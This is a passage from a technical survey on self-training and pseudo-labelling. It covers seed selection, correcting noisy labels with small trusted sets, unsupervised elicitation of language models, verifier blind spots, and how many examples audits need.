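The average gain is useful, but the top-ranked seeds never beat the random average by two standard deviations, so some random sets probably did better. On "degree", the top-ranked seeds did worse than most random sets. To automate the test, Kiso and colleagues assumed that the top-ranked examples would have the most frequent sense, instead of having a person check them. A person might have noticed if that assumption was wrong for "degree".

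The stop lists helped less. Kiso and colleagues tested lists of ten items on the second most frequent sense of the same nouns. Precision rose for all nine nouns, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

### Choosing the next seed after each label

Ehara and colleagues let the program choose seeds one at a time. It starts with one labelled example per class, picks another for a person to label, and updates its scores. It computes the scores with the regularised Laplacian, Komachi and colleagues' method, which keeps some weight on the seeds. Ehara and colleagues proved that scoring examples this way is equivalent to drawing a flat boundary between classes, with each unlabelled example's score proportional to its distance from the boundary.

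This suggests two ways to choose the next example. The margin rule picks the example closest to the boundary, where the program is least certain. If two classes overlap heavily, however, it may keep choosing examples from the overlap and neglect the rest of the data. The other rule, expected model rotation, picks the example whose label would turn the boundary most on average. For example *i*, the expected rotation is

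$$g_i=\sum_k p_i(k)\,\big(1-|\cos\theta_{i,k}|\big)$$

where *p*ᵢ(*k*) is the estimated probability that a person will give it label *k*, and θ is the angle by which that label would turn the boundary.

Suppose that one example is equally likely to be an animal or a car, and either label would turn the boundary by 20 degrees. A second example is 80 percent likely to be an animal, which would turn the boundary by 10 degrees, but the label "car" would turn it by 60. If rotation is measured as one minus the cosine of the angle, the expected rotation is 0.06 for the first example and 0.11 for the second. The margin rule would select the first because its label is more uncertain, while the rotation rule would select the second because the less likely label would turn the boundary so far.

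In experiments by Ehara and colleagues, the best rule for choosing seeds depended on both the data and the number of labels, as it does in active learning. They averaged 30 trials on each dataset. On about 31,000 names in 23 overlapping classes, the rotation rule did best with both 46 and 460 seeds, while the margin rule did worse than random selection. On 4,000 newsgroup posts from eight distinct topics, the margin rule did best with 500 seeds. On overlapping classes of unequal size, the rotation rule did best with 100 seeds and the margin rule with 1,000.

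### Seeds that fit the wrong category

Seeds can be typical, unambiguous and varied and still fit more than one category. Min and Grishman (2011), in *Fine-grained Entity Set Refinement with User Feedback*, describe a list of national capitals that grew to include other major cities. New York was one of the top errors because newspapers also write about its embassies and call it a "capital" of finance. Major cities form a coherent category, so a program could find it from many different seed sets and give the result a high confidence score.

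Choosing by scores that reward coherence can therefore lead to the wrong target. When Eisner and Karakos chose a classifier for "duty" by agreement alone, it was 64.7 percent accurate, while always picking the more common sense would have been 70.1 percent accurate. For "land", the chosen classifier was 67.5 percent accurate, compared with 76.6 percent for the more common sense. The seeds for "land" were "claims" and "production", so the classifier may have separated debates about land claims from debates about farming. Choosing for high robustness also gave a poor classifier for "land", with 71.7 percent accuracy.

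The combined score avoided these failures because the tuning words showed which signs usually accompany a real difference in meaning. But it reflects only what word senses look like in general, so if a word's occurrences divide neatly in two ways, the score doesn't indicate which division the designer wants.

The other methods get their information about the target in different ways, and at different costs.

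| Method | Human information about the target | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality ranking in the *FixMatch* test | Labels for every training image | Training many classifiers |
| Farthest-point sampling | None until people label the chosen examples | One pass through a model per example |
| Scoring 200 grown classifiers | None for the word itself | Eleven runs of the loop per seed pair |
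| Graph ranking | A check of the top-ranked items | One long run of the loop |
| Expected model rotation | One new label at a time | Estimating the effect of each possible label |

Choosing typical seeds can make this problem worse. Paris, London and Tokyo are typical capitals, but they are also typical major cities. Canberra is a less typical capital and a better clue to the intended category, but newspapers mention it less often, so it gives the program fewer contexts for finding other capitals.

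Min and Grishman measured part of this trade-off. They started with six random seeds and added one correct example in each of ten rounds. In one version, they added the correct example most similar to the average of the current seeds. In another, they considered the ten candidates closest to that average and preferred those that occurred in the widest range of contexts. The table gives R-precision in percent, averaged over 40 runs.

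| Category | Most similar example | Example with more contexts |
|---|---|---|
| National capitals | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Information technology companies | 32.7 | 44.5 |
| New York City neighbourhoods | 20.6 | 24.8 |

Examples with more contexts helped in all three categories, but after ten additions only about a third of the names in the list of capitals were correct. Adding examples labelled as errors, such as New York, raised the figures to 34.3, 48.1 and 26.2 percent.

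## Using trusted examples to check and correct the loop

A vetted set too small to train a good model can still be large enough to measure a model's errors. Designers can use those measurements to correct training on other labels, choose between candidate models, or detect when a loop has stopped working.

### Correcting predictable confusion

Suppose a program has labelled thousands of sentences that contain "drug" and often mistakes the narcotic sense for the medical one. A new classifier trained on these labels would learn the mistake. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, describe a correction that needs only a small trusted set:

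1. Train a first classifier to predict the untrusted labels, mistakes included.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each class and average the probabilities it gives to each label. These averages form a confusion matrix with one row for each true class.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the true class. Use the matrix to convert its output into a prediction of the untrusted label, and compare that prediction with the label.
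4. Include the trusted examples in this training, without the conversion.

Here is an invented matrix for "drug":

| True sense | Labelled medical | Labelled narcotic |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Narcotic | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Most sentences of both kinds have the medical label, so ordinary training would produce a classifier that always answers "medical". With the correction, if the second classifier gives the medical sense a probability of *g*, it predicts the label "medical" with probability

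$$0.9g+0.6(1-g)=0.6+0.3g$$

Of the narcotic sentences, 60 percent are labeled "medical", and the prediction matches this rate when *g* = 0. Of the medical sentences, 90 percent are labeled "medical", and matching that rate requires *g* = 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier gives the right answers, even though most narcotic sentences have the wrong label.

The correction fails if the rows are identical, because the labels then contain no information about the sense. Small errors in the matrix do less harm. If the trusted examples gave 0.5 instead of 0.6, narcotic sentences would get *g* = 0.25 and still be classified correctly. With 20 trusted narcotic sentences, the standard error of that entry is at most 0.11.

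Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. In one test, they changed a share of each class's labels to one other class and averaged the results over shares from 0 to 100 percent. In another, they used labels from a briefly trained network that were 40 percent accurate. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Source of wrong labels | Trusted share of data | Trusted examples only | All labels, uncorrected | All labels, corrected |
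|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic swaps | 5% | 39.6 | 53.3 | 6.6 |
| Weak network | 1% | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| Weak network | 5% | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
| Weak network | 10% | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 |

Pseudo-labels resemble the weak network's labels, for which the correction helped much less, probably because the matrix treats all examples of a class alike. A self-trained model might mislabel every narcotic sentence that mentions a prescription and get the rest right. The matrix would record how many narcotic sentences have the wrong label, but not which ones.

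Self-training could be even harder to correct. The researchers flattened the weak network's probabilities and drew its labels at random from them, so many of the mistakes were scattered and partly cancelled out. A loop that keeps its most confident labels would make more consistent mistakes. Its pattern of mistakes would also change as the model learned, so the matrix would need re-estimating each round.

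A shortage of trusted examples was not the main obstacle to correcting systematic swaps. On a similar image set with 100 classes and 25 trusted images per class, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one lowered the error by only about one point.

### Choosing among candidate answers

If half the data are wrong, it may be impossible to tell which half from the data alone. For example, measurements might form two clusters of the same size and shape, one real and one fake. No algorithm can tell which cluster is real, but an algorithm can return the centre of each, and a single trusted measurement may then be enough to choose between them.

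Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) proved a guarantee based on this idea in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. Suppose a share α of the data is drawn independently from the real distribution and the rest could be anything, even data chosen by an adversary. Under certain conditions, an efficient algorithm can return about 1/α candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If 20 percent of the data are real, that means about five candidates. The number of trusted examples needed to choose among the candidates grows only logarithmically with their number.

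The guarantee works because false data that resemble the real data can't move the answer far, while false data that look very different form a separate cluster. For estimating an average in *d* dimensions, it requires at least about *d*/α data points and a limit σ on the spread of the real data in every direction. The best candidate's error is then at most a constant times

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

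For other problems, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere. Charikar and colleagues also give a bound for linear classification, but it is nearly useless because a classifier that always answers "50 percent" can satisfy it.

Trusted examples can only select from a list of candidates, so the result is no better than the best one. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the final answer was rough too.

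In practice, a designer could pick the candidate that gets the most trusted examples right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the risk of picking one that is worse than the best by Δ or more stays below 5 percent with

$$k=\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{m-1}{0.05}$$

random trusted examples, where *m* is the number of candidates. For a gap of 30 percentage points, 98 examples are enough for five candidates, and 185 are enough for 200, the number of classifiers that Eisner and Karakos scored for each word. The size of the gap matters far more than the number of candidates. Ruling out candidates only three points worse than the best would take 100 times as many examples.

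The theorem does not cover self-training directly, because correct pseudo-labels come mostly from examples the model finds easy and so are not independent draws from the real distribution. But a designer can still produce candidates by running the loop from several seed sets. Trusted examples help to choose between the candidates only where the candidates disagree, so it makes sense to have people label those examples first. For instance, Canberra and New York can be used to distinguish a list of national capitals from a list of major cities, but Paris can't because it belongs on both.

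### A few careful labels or many cheap ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed labelling budget between careful labels, at a notional $1 each, and cheap labels from a small language model, at $0.10 each. They trained Llama-3 8B on different mixtures, using the cheap labels first and then the careful ones. The table gives the best average accuracy on three sets of yes-or-no questions. The last column is calculated from the share of cheap labels and the two prices.

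| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap share of labels | Cheap share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With a small budget, hundreds of cheap labels improved the model somewhat, while a few dozen careful labels were too few to train it. Once the model had learned most of what it could from cheap labels, money was better spent on careful ones. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 70 to 75 percent on a $65 budget, and the quality of those two labels made little difference.

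Larger models seem to need fewer careful labels. On a broad exam-style test, 256 careful labels brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge but did not reliably do the same for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy with only 10 careful labels, though OpenAI's earlier training may have prepared it for such questions.

The budget leaves out the large cost of the 8,000 true labels per task that Mallen and Belrose used to train the small labelling model. The "cheap" labels therefore contained information from many careful ones. They also trained in one pass, while errors in a self-training loop can grow over many rounds. The dollar thresholds will therefore not carry over to such a loop, though the general pattern may.

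### How far a model gets without labels

A model may already understand a task well enough to label the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that fit together according to the model. It gives a set of labels the score

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labels})-\text{number of contradictions}$$

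where α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct.

The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, repairs any contradictions and recomputes the score. The search keeps the new label if the score rises. It may also keep a label that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

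| Task | Accuracy with provided labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Guessing a blog author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 |

The starting labels had a limited effect because the program could revise its early choices. On TruthfulQA, a search that began with only wrong labels ended moderately worse than one that began with correct labels.

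ICM fails when the model has no information about what people want. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) can help explain this result. It treats coherence as a preference for labels to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, and this preference complements human supervision. Few pretrained models would assign high probability to labels that follow a rule about the sun without being shown examples.

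In a follow-up paper, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that much simpler methods do almost as well. They put the model's own predictions into its next prompt as examples and removed contradictions after each round. This recovered 83 to 100 percent of the difference between using no examples and using many with true labels. Even examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 percent, probably because they showed the model what the task was.

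With more data, human labels again had an advantage. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, accuracy with true labels rose by about ten points. Most label-free methods did not improve, and some collapsed to 50 to 55 percent.

An attempt to reproduce ICM on the Alpaca data also ran into trouble. With the published code and settings, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required trusted labels to identify it. The TruthfulQA result has another weakness, because the rule against contradictions used the true labels to determine which answers had to agree. One obviously false answer could therefore settle the labels of several harder ones.

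In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods on less convenient data. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as they were about mathematics.

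Unbalanced data caused problems too. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples of computer commands were safe, no method that used those examples had more than a 75 percent chance of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one. A classifier trained on true labels for an unrelated task, comparing numbers, reached 87 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. Trusted examples from an easier task can help, though not reliably. Combining them with label-free training did not solve the problem.

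Some of these "label-free" results also used a little human information. Several methods find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, but do not determine which end means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the better score. Outside an experiment, someone would need a few trusted examples to make that choice.

### Errors that the checker misses

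A checker can reject only the mistakes it recognises, so its reports are a misleading measure of the loop's accuracy. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this with mathematics problems. A small model answered each problem, and a second model judged the solution without seeing the answer key. A stronger model replaced the rejected answers, and the small model trained on the replacements. The researchers used the key only to measure errors. The checker played the same role as in pure self-training, although here the corrections came from a stronger model.

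According to the checker, about 3 percent of the final answers were wrong in every round, but the true error rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent. Training was making the small model worse, and the checker's figures did not show it. Rajput and colleagues ran the experiment with only one random seed, so the error rate could change differently across rounds in another run, but the gap between the two rates is probably too large to be due to chance.

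A checker's blind spot, written *f* in the earlier formulas, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With the same checker, *f* rose from 0.12 for answers from a model with half a billion parameters to 0.55 for answers from one with 14 billion, because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, a stronger checker reduced *f* from 0.42 to about 0.05, but it also rejected some correct answers, since it rejected 46 percent of all answers when only 39 percent were wrong.

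A simple count shows what can happen if training works. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker catches 280 of the mistakes and misses 120. If training eliminates every kind of mistake that the checker catches and leaves the others alone, the checker will find no errors, but 12 percent of the answers will still be wrong. In general, the remaining error is

$$q_0f_0-\gamma q_0(1-f_0)$$

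where *q*₀ is the starting error rate, *f*₀ is the starting blind spot, and γ measures how much learning from the visible mistakes also corrects the hidden ones.

Rajput and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. The error rate fell from 33 to 25 percent, while the checker's estimate stayed near 5 percent. When the model also trained on its own accepted answers, as most self-training loops do, the error levelled off at 30 percent. None of the loops they built with real language models improved the small model, so they could not test the formula in those loops.

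In the simulation, four checkers with independent blind spots lowered the remaining error from 25 to 14 percent. Checking a random 40 percent of answers against the truth and training on the results lowered it only to 22 percent, because most of those answers did not contain mistakes that the checker had missed. Discovering that a loop needs repair takes fewer random checks than repairing it.

In the mathematics experiment, for example, 40 random checks in a round would probably have been enough. Four or more errors would have turned up only 3 percent of the time if the true error rate had been 3 percent, but 83 percent of the time if it had been 14 percent, the lowest true rate that Rajput and colleagues measured.

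### How many examples an audit needs

Detecting a smaller change takes more examples. Suppose a model starts at 90 percent accuracy and the designer wants to know if it falls to 85. For a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, the required number is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

With *p*₀ = 0.90 and *p*₁ = 0.85, this gives about 250 held-out examples, and the alarm goes off below about 87 percent. The number of examples depends heavily on the designer's assumptions.

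| Audit | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Fall from 90% to 85%, starting accuracy known exactly | about 250 |
| Same fall, starting accuracy measured on a separate sample of equal size | about 540 in each sample |
| Same fall, false-alarm risk of 0.5% | about 460 |
| Fall from 90% to 88%, starting accuracy known exactly | about 1,470 |

The stricter false-alarm rule is useful for long runs. If each of ten independent audits has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a healthy loop has a 40 percent chance of at least one. At 0.5 percent per audit, that chance is about 5 percent.

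To show that errors are rare, a designer can check a random sample of the accepted pseudo-labels. If 1 percent of them were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 4.9 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. Finding no errors in 300 therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Finding one error raises that limit to about 1.6 percent. The sample has to come from the labels that the checker accepted, because those are the ones used in training.

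Measuring the checker's blind spot requires wrong answers, which may be scarce. If 20 percent of answers are wrong, an audit of 300 answers contains only about 60 wrong ones. An estimated blind spot of 0.30 would have a margin of error of about 0.12.

### Keeping the audit set separate and current

If the model trains on the audit examples, it can learn their answers without getting better at anything else, and the audit will miss a decline. The audit can also miss a decline if the designer has used its examples to estimate a confusion matrix, tune a threshold or choose a model. If the designer picks the best of 20 equally good models by their scores on 250 examples, the winning score could overstate a true accuracy of 90 percent by up to about 3.5 points. A designer with 500 trusted examples might use half to correct and steer the loop and keep the other half for audits.

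An audit set also goes out of date when the tasks change. R-Zero's pseudo-labels became less accurate as its proposer moved on to questions the solver answered inconsistently, and a fixed set of easier questions could have missed this. People could label a random sample of each round's new tasks to check whether the current pseudo-labels are right. The original audit questions are still useful for checking whether the model has kept the ability it was supposed to learn. If the score falls only on the new sample, the tasks may have become harder.

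Fresh audits become harder as tasks approach the limits of what people can judge. On yes-or-no questions, if 5 percent of the audit labels are wrong at random, a model that is 90 percent accurate will score 86 percent, and if its accuracy falls to 85 percent, it will score 81.5 percent. Detecting that drop would take about 400 examples instead of 250. If people make the same mistakes as the model, a larger sample won't help, because the audit will count those mistakes as correct answers.
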